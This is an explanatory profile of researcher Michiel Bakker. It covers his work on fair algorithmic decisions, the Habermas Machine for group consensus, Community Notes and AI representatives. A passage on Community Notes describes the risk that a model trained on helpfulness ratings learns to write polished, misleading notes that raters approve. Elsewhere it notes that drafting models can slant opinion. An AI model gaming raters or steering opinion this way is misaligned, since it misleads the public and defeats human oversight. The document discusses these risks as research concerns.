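# Michiel Bakker: from the MIT Media Lab to Google DeepMind and the MIT faculty

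## From physics in Delft to a doctorate on fair decisions at the MIT Media Lab

Michiel Bakker is a computer scientist who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) can help groups of people decide together. He is an assistant professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Michiel Anton Bakker*, his faculty page at the MIT Sloan business school, lists both posts. He took two degrees in physics at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, helped start a company in London, and then earned a doctorate in computer science at MIT in September 2020 under Alex "Sandy" Pentland. He went on to DeepMind, where he helped build AI systems that draft statements a divided group can agree on, and later returned to MIT as a faculty member.

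Much of Bakker's work after his doctorate uses language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict what comes next, which lets them answer questions, summarise and draft. Developers adapt an existing model to a particular task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on examples or people's ratings. Alignment means making an AI system act as people intend and in keeping with their values. This is harder when people want different things, because the designer then needs a method of preference aggregation, such as voting, to combine many people's preferences into one choice or ranking. Before a vote, the members of a group usually deliberate, which means they exchange reasons about the issue.

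Bakker's doctoral research started from a simpler situation, in which one decision maker (a bank, a doctor, a welfare agency) must judge many people on incomplete information and wants to do so fairly.

### Delft, London and the Human Dynamics group

At Delft, Bakker worked on quantum computing, which stores information in qubits, the quantum counterparts of ordinary bits. The Hanson Lab at QuTech, Delft's quantum institute, lists him as a former master's student, and he also did research in IBM's quantum computing programme. Some of the results came out years later. TU Delft lists him as a co-author of a 2019 article in *Physical Review X* on a ten-qubit register with a memory of up to one minute. By then he was already publishing on algorithmic fairness at MIT.

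Between studying physics and joining MIT, Bakker co-founded a start-up. MIT Media Lab's *Michiel Bakker*, his student profile, describes it only as an e-commerce company in London. Data-Pop Alliance's *Michiel Bakker* identifies it as Bloomon, which sells flowers online. Van Gogh Museum's *About bloomon* names three other people as founders of the parent company in 2014, so Bakker's part was probably in the London business.

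At MIT he joined Human Dynamics, Pentland's research group at the Media Lab, with a Jacobs Presidential Fellowship. Pentland had helped create the Media Lab and, according to MIT Media Lab's *Alex 'Sandy' Pentland*, has advised more than 80 doctoral students. His group works in computational social science, the study of social behaviour through large amounts of digital data. Its researchers use the traces people leave through mobile phones, electronic ID badges and digital media to work out who meets whom and how habits or information spread, whereas a conventional sociologist might ask a thousand people whom they talk to. MIT Media Lab's *Human Dynamics* describes the ambition as a "god's eye" view of how people interact across a whole city. Pentland calls the approach "social physics", which Social Science Bites' *Sandy Pentland on Social Physics* (2017) describes as a data-centric view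 of culture and society.

Bakker's homepage lists a study from these years that used mobile phone metadata to measure the integration of Syrian refugees in Turkey, a project close to the group's core method. With Kevin Hu and others, he worked on VizML, a machine learning system that recommends ways to visualise a dataset, and on Sherlock, which detects what kind of data a table contains. He also worked with Alejandro Noriega-Campero, another member of Pentland's circle, on how governments choose the recipients of social programmes, an interest he pursued throughout his thesis.

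### Fairness when information costs money

In his thesis, *Improving fairness in budget-constrained algorithmic decision-making*, Bakker (2020) noted that most research on fair machine learning had assumed a static setting, in which a program classifies each person once, using the information it already has. In practice, a doctor who is unsure of a diagnosis orders another test, and a bank can ask a loan applicant for more papers. Each piece of information (a "feature" in machine learning) costs something, and the decision maker has a limited budget to spread over everybody. Bakker proposed three methods for dividing that budget fairly, with guarantees for population groups or for individuals.

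Fairness here mostly concerns how a model's mistakes are distributed across groups. A model that predicts illness can raise a false alarm about a healthy patient (a false positive) or miss a sick one (a false negative), and either mistake may be more common in one group than another. One established remedy equalised the error rates by randomising some decisions about the better-served group. In *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues (2018) objected that this throws away information. It also does not improve predictions for the worse-served group, and it adds errors in the other group that fall on people at random.

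Their alternative was to collect more information about people who are hard to classify. One version collects the same number of features for everyone in a group, but the number differs between groups. The other keeps collecting features for each individual until the program's confidence in its classification is high enough. They tested this on public datasets, the largest from a 2016 Mexican survey of 70,305 households, 36% of them poor by the official line. For the same average number of features per person, setting the number by group gave both groups fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than randomisation did. Setting it by individual tended to do better still.

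The advantage exists only when information is scarce, since a decision maker who already has every feature has nothing left to acquire. Extra information also can't always close the gap in error rates between groups. On a census dataset about income, the researchers found no setting that gave white and non-white people both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, so they left the dataset out of that comparison.

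*DADI* (Bakker, Riverón Valdés and colleagues, 2019) took a different approach in the same period. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, to train an agent to choose which feature to collect next and when to stop. A second program tried to predict a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity, from the collected features, and the agent earned a reward when the prediction was wrong. The aim was demographic parity, which means that each group receives positive decisions at the same rate. This suits medicine and credit less well, because groups may differ in how often they are ill or default, and forcing equal rates can then make the predictions less accurate.

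### When to stop asking

The most fully developed method determines when to stop gathering information and make a decision. *Fair enough* (Bakker, Valdés et al., 2020) proposed confidence thresholds for this, and *Beyond Reasonable Doubt* (Bakker, Tu et al., 2021) developed the guarantee for individuals. The second title comes from criminal law, where the prosecution, not the defendant, has to find the evidence. By analogy, the decision maker should carry the "burden of uncertainty". A hiring manager who cannot confidently assess an unconventional CV should find out more before rejecting the candidate.

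The mathematics is short. Suppose that a model gives a patient a probability p of being ill, and that the model is calibrated, meaning that of all the patients to whom it gives 70%, about 70% really are ill. Measure the error as the distance between the prediction and the truth, where the truth is 1 for ill and 0 for healthy. With probability p the patient is ill and the error is 1 − p; with probability 1 − p the patient is healthy and the error is p. The expected error is therefore

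r = 2p(1 − p).

It is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches either end. The decision maker picks a target error β, the same for everyone, and solves for the two values of p at which r equals β:

upper threshold = ½ + ½√(1 − 2β), lower threshold = ½ − ½√(1 − 2β).

A target of 0.18 puts the thresholds at 0.9 and 0.1. (This does not mean that 18% of diagnoses will be wrong. A doctor who calls a patient ill at exactly 90% will be wrong one time in ten; the 0.18 also counts the remaining doubt about the patients whom the doctor gets right.)

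Suppose two patients each start with a 30% probability of illness. For the first, a blood test raises the probability to 55%, a scan to 78% and a specialist's examination to 92%, and the doctor diagnoses the illness. For the second, a blood test lowers it to 6%, and the doctor sends the patient home. The doctor has used four tests in total. If the doctor had given each patient two tests instead, the first would have been diagnosed at 78%, with an expected error of 0.34, and the second would have had an extra test that hardly mattered.

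If every patient stops exactly at a threshold, every patient faces the same expected error. Bakker and his co-authors call this individual error parity. Equal error between groups follows, because identical numbers have the same average however one divides the population. The doctor doesn't need to know who belongs to which group, and the result covers groups that nobody defined in advance.

It does not, however, equalise each kind of mistake separately. Under a common target β, a group's false negative rate is β/(2μ), where μ is the share of the group that is actually ill. (This rate, too, is based on probabilities. It is the average probability of being healthy that the model gives to people who are ill.) With β at 0.18, the rate is 0.225 for a group in which 40% are ill and 0.45 for a group in which 20% are ill. To bring the second group down to 0.225, the doctor would need about 95% or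 5% confidence for its members, while 90% or 10% would still be enough for the others. Bakker and colleagues derive such group-specific thresholds but concede that people could see them as unfair in themselves. The thresholds also require the doctor to know each patient's group, and the guarantee to individuals then holds only within a group.

### What the tests found

Bakker and colleagues tested the thresholds on the Mexican households and on census income data. They compared them with a rule that gave everyone the same number of features, keeping the model and the method of choosing the next feature the same. In the Mexican data, rural households were harder to classify than urban ones. Even with all 99 features, the model classified 74.0% of rural households correctly, compared with 76.9% of urban ones. The thresholds allocated more of the feature budget to rural households, although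 the program was not given data on whether a household was rural. At the same accuracy, they also left smaller disparities than the equal-budget rule, both between the two groups and between individuals.

The method works less well when the target error is strict. With every feature available, the model classified 75.9% of all households correctly. If every household had reached the 90% or 10% threshold, at least 90% of classifications would have been right, so for many households the questions must run out first. These people are left between the thresholds with a higher expected error than the rest, and if one group has more of them, the gap between groups reopens. Bakker and his co-authors give the example of a bank that accepts an error of 1%, which by the formula would need to be about 99.5% sure in either direction. The method therefore equalises error between groups best when the decision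 maker tolerates a fair amount of it, which is hardly the case in a hospital or a criminal court. They advise against setting the target too low, or else suggest withholding a decision about anyone who doesn't reach a threshold and looking for more informative features. They also point out that the people who compiled these datasets chose questions that work for the majority. The method would have a better chance with a dataset that included questions useful for only a few people, but they had none to test.

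Two smaller problems affect even those who reach a threshold. The first is that probabilities move in jumps and can overshoot it, so the patient who stopped at 92% has an expected error of 0.15 and the one who stopped at 6% has 0.11, instead of 0.18 each. The researchers corrected for this with a separate validation set. The second problem, calibration, is more serious. The guarantee of equal error depends on accurate probabilities, but a model can be calibrated on average and still be systematically wrong about a particular kind of person. The guarantee then fails for those people without anyone noticing.

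The method also raises a privacy concern. If the training data contain few members of a minority, the model will be less confident about them and the program will ask them more questions. Bakker and his co-authors acknowledge that this may add to the burden on communities that the police already watch too closely. In the method's defence, they cite the European Union's data protection law, which requires organisations to collect no more data than they need. A program that stops once it is confident collects less than one that asks everybody every question. The method can therefore reduce the total amount of data collected while distributing the collection less equally, and its thresholds do not account for this inequality.

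### Who receives social benefits

The second part of the thesis examines an area where such decisions already affect millions of households. Many governments in poorer countries have no reliable records of what people earn, so they allocate cash transfers and other help using a proxy means test, a statistical model that estimates how poor a household is from things an interviewer can observe or ask about. When the test produces a false negative, a poor family gets no help. According to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026), at least fifty low- and middle-income countries select recipients with such tests.

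Bakker found bias in models then in use in the developing world. He proposed a decision support tool that addresses the bias and takes account of the many parties with a say in who should get help. Noriega-Campero, Bakker, Pentland and three colleagues published a paper on the same subject, *Algorithmic targeting of social policies*, in 2020. Prosperia, a commercial offshoot of Pentland's laboratory, works on fairness in social services throughout Latin America.

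A government can improve the targeting of aid by paying for longer interviews and more accurate models, or it can put that money into the transfers and reach more families with a cruder test. Researchers had studied the accuracy of proxy means tests on three continents, but *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* reports that little of that work compared the two kinds of spending.

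## Consensus-finding language models at DeepMind

At DeepMind, Bakker moved from single decision makers, the subject of his thesis, to groups that have to settle a question among themselves. No public record gives the date he joined or his first job title there, and his homepage and MIT Sloan page list the post without a start date. By 2022, two years after his doctorate, he was publishing from a DeepMind address. *The Habermas Machine* (2025), Harvard EconCS's notice for an April talk, already gives his current DeepMind title.

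His homepage also lists two papers on cooperation, both written with DeepMind researchers. The 2021 paper modelled cooperation in network games, in which a player's result depends on what their neighbours in the network do. The 2023 paper used reinforcement learning to support cooperation in groups of people.

Several of his colleagues on the consensus project had backgrounds in cognitive science or neuroscience. Christopher Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, worked at DeepMind alongside his university post. By October 2024 he was also research director at the UK's AI Safety Institute, according to prog.world's *Artificial intelligence tool helps people with opposing views find common ground*. The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, is a government body that tests advanced models. Michael Henry Tessler, a cognitive scientist, has worked at DeepMind since at least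 2022. Martin Chadwick, Hannah Sheahan and the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick also worked there.

### From four or five opinions to one statement

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a model to write consensus statements for people who disagree. These were short texts meant to win agreement from as many members of a group as possible. Developers at the time usually fine-tuned language models on people's ratings as though everybody wanted the same thing.

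Each session began with a question about British policy, such as whether to lower the speed limit. Each member of a group of four or five had five minutes to write an opinion. A language model then drafted 16 candidate statements based on the question and the opinions. The model was a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The researchers had fine-tuned it on earlier drafts that participants rated highly for quality.

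A reward model then scored each draft by predicting how much each member would agree with it, given the question and that member's opinion. The researchers trained the model on pairs of statements that the same person had rated differently, so that it learned which of the two someone with a given opinion would prefer. A social welfare function, a formula that combines individual scores into one score for the group, ranked the drafts. The members saw the top-ranked draft and rated their agreement with it on a seven-point scale.

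Write u₁, …, uₙ for the predicted scores of the n members. The average rule, which economists call utilitarian, is

W = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n.

The worst-off rule, which follows the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the least satisfied member:

W = min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ).

Both belong to one family of formulas,

W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α)),

in which a larger α gives more weight to low scores. Setting α to 0 yields the average, and as α grows without limit the result approaches the lowest score. (At α = 1 the formula breaks down, and the nth root of the product of the scores takes its place.)

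Suppose that three people discuss speed limits. Statement A calls for lower limits everywhere, and statement B for lower limits near schools only. The reward model predicts these scores:

| | Ann | Ben | Carol | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 7 | 7 | 2 | 5.33 | 2 |
| Statement B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 | 5 |

The average rule picks A, and the worst-off rule picks B. The product rule also picks B, by 5.0 to 4.6.

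In the experiments, however, the choice of rule hardly mattered. Bakker and colleagues selected statements by the average, product and worst-off rules, and none of the three did best on the measure it was meant to maximize. The only clear difference was that statements with the best predicted average pleased the least satisfied member more than statements chosen by the worst-off rule, which was meant to favor that member. The researchers suggest that a draft with a high average usually raises the lowest score too. The reward model's predictions may also have been too rough to tell such drafts apart.

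According to the contribution statement, Bakker, Sheahan and Nat McAleese designed and ran the training of both models. Bakker, Chadwick, Sheahan and Summerfield built the ranking by social welfare, and Bakker and Summerfield created the questions. Chadwick and Sheahan led the online experiment and data collection, and Tessler helped with the analysis and writing.

### How well the 2022 model did

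The study involved 3,211 UK residents in 746 groups, including those who supplied the training data. The researchers wrote 152 questions by hand and had Chinchilla generate 3,500 more in the same style. They then removed questions that made no sense or seemed likely to provoke extremist or discriminatory replies, which left 2,922.

They compared the full system with Chinchilla given only instructions, Chinchilla given instructions and three examples, and their fine-tuned model without the ranking step. In a test with 224 people, the full system won 82% of its comparisons with the first and 80% of those with the second. In the main evaluation, its lead over the fine-tuned model without ranking was much narrower but statistically significant. Training on people's ratings mattered more than size. A version one fiftieth the size, trained on data from the large one, won 41% of its comparisons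 with the full system and about three quarters of those with each prompted version of Chinchilla.

Participants also preferred their favourite machine statement to their favourite opinion by another member 65% of the time. This is a fairly weak test, because the members wrote their opinions to explain their own views, not to win agreement.

About half of the questions divided the group. On these, the system produced a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with in 40.8% of rounds. Chinchilla with instructions alone did so in 33.8%, so the training and ranking raised the rate by seven percentage points.

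A statement can also please a group by being so bland that anyone would accept it. To test for this, the researchers sometimes withheld one or two of a group's five opinions from the model without telling the group. Members whose opinions were withheld agreed less with the resulting statement, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale, but rated the quality of the writing about the same. The statements did reflect what particular people had written, but occasionally followed one person too closely. In one randomly chosen example, about subsidies for house prices, the system copied one participant's opinion almost word for word, including the worry about "a handout to the idle", and ignored the member who opposed subsidies.

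The human data cost about £46,000. Ding and Ito (2023), in *Self-Agreement*, tried to do without it by having GPT-3, an OpenAI model, write both the opinions and the candidate agreements. A program then chose the candidate most textually similar to the opinions. A much smaller model trained on these choices scored about as well as GPT-3 on the same similarity measure. But three people could all reject a text that resembles their opinions, and only human ratings can show whether they do.

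### What the Habermas Machine added

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described the next system in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024). They called it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), whom they credit with the idea that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement. The system works like a mediator who meets each party in private and then proposes a text to all of them. Tessler and Bakker contributed equally and ran the experiments with Summerfield, who supervised the project with Botvinick. Chadwick and Sheahan helped develop the idea and the methods.

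The 2022 system averaged scores, which assumes that one person's 6 means the same as another's and favors anyone who exaggerates. The Habermas Machine uses only the order of preference. It uses the reward model to predict how each member would rank 16 drafts, then combines the rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares drafts two at a time. A draft that a majority prefers to each of the others wins. Sometimes no such draft exists, because majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The method then traces chains of victories from one draft to another and measures each chain's strength by its narrowest victory. The winner is the draft whose strongest chain to every rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back. Near-identical drafts don't split the vote under this rule.

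In the speed limit example, Ann and Ben outvote Carol and statement A wins, however much she dislikes it. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) proposes a stronger protection, the proportional veto core. Roughly, any share of the group can block an equal share of the possible statements, so a fifth of the members could rule out the fifth they like least. The Habermas Machine could use a voting rule that always picks a statement no part of the group has blocked.

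The other addition was a round of criticism. The machine repeated its simulated election to produce several statements, and the members ranked these themselves. Each member then privately wrote a critique of the winner. The machine drafted revised statements from the opinions, the critiques and the first winner, and the members ranked those. In three sets of groups, they preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. Because people might like whatever they have worked on longer, the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the later statements ignored the critiques. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

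### Human mediators and a citizens' assembly

The experiments took place in 2023 with 5,734 UK participants. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and chose one member of each to mediate. They trained the mediators and paid them a bonus for every statement that beat the machine's. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements averaged 126 words, against 105 for the mediators', but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers corrected for length. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative, though no better at including the minority's view. The mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat an experienced mediator.

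Agreement within groups also rose, by about eight points on average. Tessler and colleagues measured it as the gap between the shares of members on each side, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Participants said their view had stayed the same in 60% of rounds and had moved towards the group's in 30%. Majorities gained support somewhat more often than minorities did, but the statements also reflected minority opinions. Minorities made up 29% of members on average, and an analysis of the texts found that their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

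In a control experiment, members read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and the gap between their views did not change. But they could not reply to each other, so the experiment did not compare the machine with conversation. An exploratory analysis found a similar convergence when the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the effect comes from this kind of mediation rather than from AI in particular.

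For the virtual citizens' assembly, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that organises such assemblies, selected 200 people to match the UK population. They met online for three one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions in small groups. Agreement rose about as much as before. On five questions, opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. The other three shifts were statistically weaker, and views on Brexit did not change.

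Chinchilla dates from 2022, and AI systems have improved greatly since then. In 2024, the small, specially trained reward model still did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general model that was given only instructions, but that result is weak evidence about current models.

### Facts, conversation and control

The Habermas Machine does not check facts, so a mistaken belief that the members share may well end up in the statement, as Tessler and colleagues acknowledge. Their assembly also heard no expert witnesses, although real citizens' assemblies normally do. They recommend using the machine only as part of a larger process. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans, Bakker and colleagues (2025) suggest adding an AI that answers questions from vetted material, or a system in which members attach corrections to each other's claims, neither of which was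 part of the 2024 experiments. They concede that such help could end up steering the group.

A more basic objection is that agreeing on a text is not deliberation. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who co-wrote a 2024 paper on AI and democracy with Bakker, Summerfield and Tessler, made this case in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM. He argued that people learn what lies behind each other's positions through the friction of talking, which the machine removes, and that the study never measured trust, respect or empathy between participants. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández objected that the design reduces people to writing and rating opinions alone. Alessandro Volpe has questioned the machine's name. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises his argument that Habermas saw consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion,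 not as its goal. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which Bakker co-wrote, calls the procedure "a very controlled form of deliberation".

The 2025 essay replies that privacy has advantages, since people may write more honestly when nobody can judge them. Participants usually felt they had influenced the result and often reported learning about other views. The essay also defines common ground more loosely than its critics do, so a statement may record where a group disagrees, and members may accept it as a fair account without sharing every view in it. This is a good answer if the aim is to produce a document that a council or legislature can use, but it does not help much if the aim is for opponents to come to trust each other. The authors accept that nobody yet knows whether a decision can last without that trust.

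A later study of live discussion gives the critics some support. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three discussed how to allocate money to charity. Average satisfaction was 4.5 both without an AI facilitator and with either of two kinds, and members felt about equally heard. These facilitators joined a conversation instead of replacing it, so the study doesn't overturn the 2024 results, but it suggests that people who can talk to each other may gain little from an AI facilitator.

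Another concern is who controls the mediator. Palomo Hernández points out that Google gains from research that makes AI look socially useful, because a public that sees less risk in AI will demand less regulation. He also objects that a language model generated the questions for debate, although the researchers wrote the examples it imitated and vetted the results. A mediator's owner could influence opinion more directly through the wording of the statements. Tessler and colleagues checked for this in the assembly and found no significant link between the slant of the statements and the way opinion moved. Yet *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) found that language models from several families consistently add a slant when they draft or improve texts on contested topics. In its simulations, such biases grew as they spread through a social network. The Habermas Machine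 lets members criticise a statement and vote it down, a defence that those models lack, but members can only choose among statements that the machine has written.

The machine also predicts how people would vote on most of the drafts, and its predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain themselves. The 2025 essay proposes showing members these predictions so that they can correct them. According to the essay, members could learn to manipulate the result by misstating their views. It leaves open who should train and run such a system.

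The authors see scale as the main benefit, though they tested the machine only on groups of up to five. For a town of 1,000 residents, the essay describes 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. The authors warn that statements for very large groups may be short and empty. Each resident would also still have to read, write and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) tries to remove this limit by sending AI representatives instead.

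## The MIT appointment and research on AI in group decisions

Bakker returned to MIT as an assistant professor of information technology at the Sloan School of Management. He holds a junior chair there, and his full title is Mitsui Career Development Assistant Professor in Contemporary Technology, according to the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence's *People* page. MIT Sloan also lists affiliations with the Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems (LIDS), the Institute for Data, Systems, and Society (IDSS) and the Media Lab's Center for Constructive Communication. He has kept his post at Google DeepMind.

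Bakker had started at MIT by mid-2025. *Management*, MIT's catalogue listing of the Sloan faculty, included him, without the Mitsui chair, while Georgia Perakis was interim dean. MIT News dates the appointment of her successor, Richard Locke, to 1 July 2025. Bakker probably arrived before 2025, because Husband's *Meet the New MIT Sloan Faculty Members* names five newcomers for that year and he is not one of them.

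In a project from this period, Bakker, Andrew Konya, Luke Thorburn and four colleagues used AI and collective dialogues to look for common ground between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. In a collective dialogue, many people answer the same open questions and react to one another's answers. The team published the work in 2025 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Finding common ground between peacebuilders is presumably easier than finding it between the Israeli and Palestinian publics.

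### How Community Notes rewards agreement between opponents

Users of the social network X can write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other users rate the notes, and X displays only those that people with different views find helpful. X launched this system, Community Notes, in 2021. Meta later replaced its third-party fact-checkers with a version of it, and by mid-2025 YouTube and TikTok were introducing similar features.

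*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De et al., 2025) explains how Community Notes scores a note and proposes that language models write notes too. Haiwen Li works at MIT, and Bakker is the last of the nine authors. Three of the others worked on Community Notes at X.

The system models the rating r that user u gives note n as

rᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ.

Here μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and iᵤ is how generous this user is. The product fᵤ · fₙ captures viewpoint and is positive when the note's slant matches the user's and negative when they clash. The remaining term, iₙ, is the part of the note's popularity that neither generosity nor shared viewpoint explains, and the system uses it as the note's helpfulness score. The system estimates all these numbers from users' ratings of notes, so nobody has to specify which camp a user belongs to.

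Suppose a "helpful" rating counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, μ is 0.5, and no rater is unusually generous or strict. The raters come from two camps, with viewpoints of −1 and +1.

| | Helpful ratings, camp −1 | Helpful ratings, camp +1 | Helpful overall | Slant fₙ | Score iₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 18 of 18 | 0 of 2 | 90% | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note B | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 70% | 0 | 0.2 |

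Note A has more support, but its slant explains all of it. The model predicts 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1 for the first camp and 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 0 for the second, which leaves nothing for the score, iₙ. Note B has no slant, so its extra popularity goes into iₙ and it ranks higher. The Habermas Machine's voting rule would let an 18 to 2 majority carry a statement, whereas Community Notes discounts such a majority if its members usually agree with one another.

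### Language models write and people judge

Li and colleagues propose that people and language models submit notes to the same pool and that only people rate them. Their central argument is that public trust in Community Notes depends more on who rates the notes than on who drafts them. A model could find posts that are spreading fast, search for evidence and write a note within minutes. People would still write notes, with or without AI help, and Li and colleagues expect them to do better than models on breaking news, on niche subjects, and when a note requires understanding how readers will interpret a post.

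Li and colleagues also suggest training the models on ratings from the whole community, rather than from the small group of paid raters that developers commonly rely on. They call this method reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would first predict how different types of user would rate a draft. The system would compute the draft's expected iₙ from these simulated ratings, and the language model would learn to write notes with a high expected iₙ. Bakker's 2022 system at DeepMind worked in much the same way. Li and colleagues base the prediction step on Supernotes, an earlier project on consensus in crowd-sourced fact-checking by Soham De, Bakker, Jay Baxter and Martin Saveski.

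The most serious risk they name comes from training the model on raters' judgments of helpfulness, because a note can look helpful and still be false. A model that learns to win high ratings may become good at writing polished, neutral-sounding notes that mislead, and a more capable one could also assemble convincing evidence for them. Human raters are the safeguard against this, but the training would teach the model which misleading notes raters tend to approve.

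As a remedy, Li and colleagues suggest that two AIs debate each note. One would check the sources and attack the reasoning, the other would defend the note, and the rater would decide between them. This could help a rater who has two minutes and no background in the subject, but it would also bring AI into the judging, which their overall proposal depends on keeping human. They acknowledge that the debating AIs could make the same errors as the AIs that write the notes.

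Another problem is that models can produce notes much faster than people can rate them. The system could reuse an approved note when the same claim appears in a new post, or group near-identical notes and show raters a few distinct ones. Filtering notes this way would give considerable power to whoever runs the filter, since a note that no rater sees can't be approved.

Li and colleagues also worry that human volunteers will lose interest once machines write most of the notes, and that the machines' writing will converge on a bland, inoffensive style. They propose rewarding models for new approaches as well as for high predicted scores. Their paper sets out a research agenda and does not test the combined system, so it is unknown whether raters would catch a persuasive falsehood often enough.

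### Accepting a decision one voted against

Community Notes can leave a post without a note when the two sides don't agree on one. A government often has to make a decision that some people will dislike, such as whether to raise the minimum wage. Political scientists call it losers' consent when people accept a decision as legitimate even though they didn't get the outcome they wanted. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested whether hearing from other participants makes losers' consent more likely. Suyash Fulay and Prerna Ravi of MIT co-led the study, and Bakker worked on it with Shrestha Mohanty and Deb Roy, also of MIT, and Emily Kubin of Oxford.

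Participants first talked for about 45 minutes with an AI interviewer that spoke its questions aloud. It followed a script about their lives and their views on work but could ask follow-up questions. It asked, for example, whether immigration policy had ever affected them or someone close to them at work. The researchers collected more than 90 interviews in two days, which would have been hard to do with human interviewers.

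The language model GPT-4.1 then extracted passages relevant to a proposal from each transcript, prioritizing personal experiences over bare opinions. It also predicted the speaker's support for the proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. The predictions matched the speakers' stated positions 82% of the time.

A week later, participants voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong preference for domestic over foreign applicants. Some of them then saw a chart with a small figure for every interviewee. Figures further to the right represented people who supported the proposal more, and higher figures represented people with more relevant experience. Clicking on a figure opened a short life story with clips of the person's voice. Everyone who saw the chart had to open three profiles, one each for low, medium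 and high support, and guess how each person would vote.

The experiment had a 2×2 design that varied the interview and the chart independently. Of the 181 participants, 42 had both, 48 had only the interview, 44 had only the chart and 47 had neither. All of them then learned that the vote had gone against them, a result the researchers had arranged in advance. For participants who saw the chart, the researchers chose a set of profiles in which most opposed the participant's view.

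### What the chart changed and for whom

Fulay and colleagues estimated each outcome Y, such as trust, with the equation

Y = β₀ + β₁ · AI + β₂ · Viz + β₃ · (AI × Viz) + controls.

AI is 1 for people who took the interview and Viz is 1 for people who saw the chart; each is 0 otherwise. The effect of the chart is therefore β₂ for people who didn't take the interview and β₂ + β₃ for people who did. The results are in standard deviations, which measure how much people's answers vary.

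Among people who were not interviewed, the chart raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 and understanding of how the decision was made by 0.77, which are large effects for a survey experiment. Participants also saw others as more rational and more worthy of respect. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by 0.34, though the evidence for this was weaker. People said their views had shifted somewhat, but their support for the policies hardly changed, so the chart seems to have made them more willing to accept decisions they disagreed with.

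For trust, however, β₃ was −0.53, which leaves an effect of only 0.18 for people who had taken the interview. The gain in how much people said they learned about the topics also shrank, from 0.93 to 0.21. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewed participants felt more invested and took defeat harder. The largest gains in the experiment were among people who had listened to others without giving an interview themselves, but in real use, the people affected by a decision would presumably give the interviews that make up the chart.

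People who took the interview felt more heard, by 0.51, and reported learning more about the topics. The interviewer had told them nothing about the topics, so they may have learned by talking through their own views.

The chart did not consistently make people more curious about the other participants or more willing to engage with them. In follow-up conversations with 22 people, some wanted to talk to those they had heard, but one said, "I don't feel any connection to a stranger just by hearing a story". Another feared that meeting people with opposing views would end badly. Hearing about differences can make divisions more visible, and Fulay and colleagues think the system should also point out what people have in common and let them talk after the decision.

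It is hard to tell which part of the chart caused the effects. People in the comparison groups saw the result and a brief justification but nothing about the other voters, and some doubted that other voters existed. A simple breakdown of opinions with written reasons might have reassured them almost as well as recorded voices. Participants who listened to more audio felt somewhat more connected to others, but they had chosen how long to listen, and more listening had little effect on most other measures.

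The staged results also show a danger. One participant who had not seen the chart correctly suspected that the vote was "rigged". Another, who had seen it, at first doubted the percentages but decided that the profiles were genuine after hearing their own recording among them. The profiles were genuine, but the researchers had selected them to produce a particular majority. A dishonest organiser could do the same, and the voices would make the result more believable. Higher trust is good only if the process is trustworthy, so a public version would need an independent check on whose profiles appear and how the system counts the votes.

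### What makes an AI representative faithful

Bakker has also worked on AI agents that take part in discussions on behalf of absent people, to save them time. He and his co-authors call this AI-delegated deliberation. He wrote an early paper on it, *Language agents as digital representatives in collective decision-making*, with Daniel Jarrett and other DeepMind colleagues. The paper first appeared at a 2023 workshop.

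According to *Habermolt*, Jarrett and colleagues define a faithful representative as an agent that leads the group to the same outcome as if the absent person had taken part. If Ann sends an agent to the discussion of speed limits, it doesn't have to use her words or arguments, as long as the group ends up with the same statement it would have reached with her there. Jarrett and colleagues fine-tuned language models to act as representatives and showed that the models could come close to this standard.

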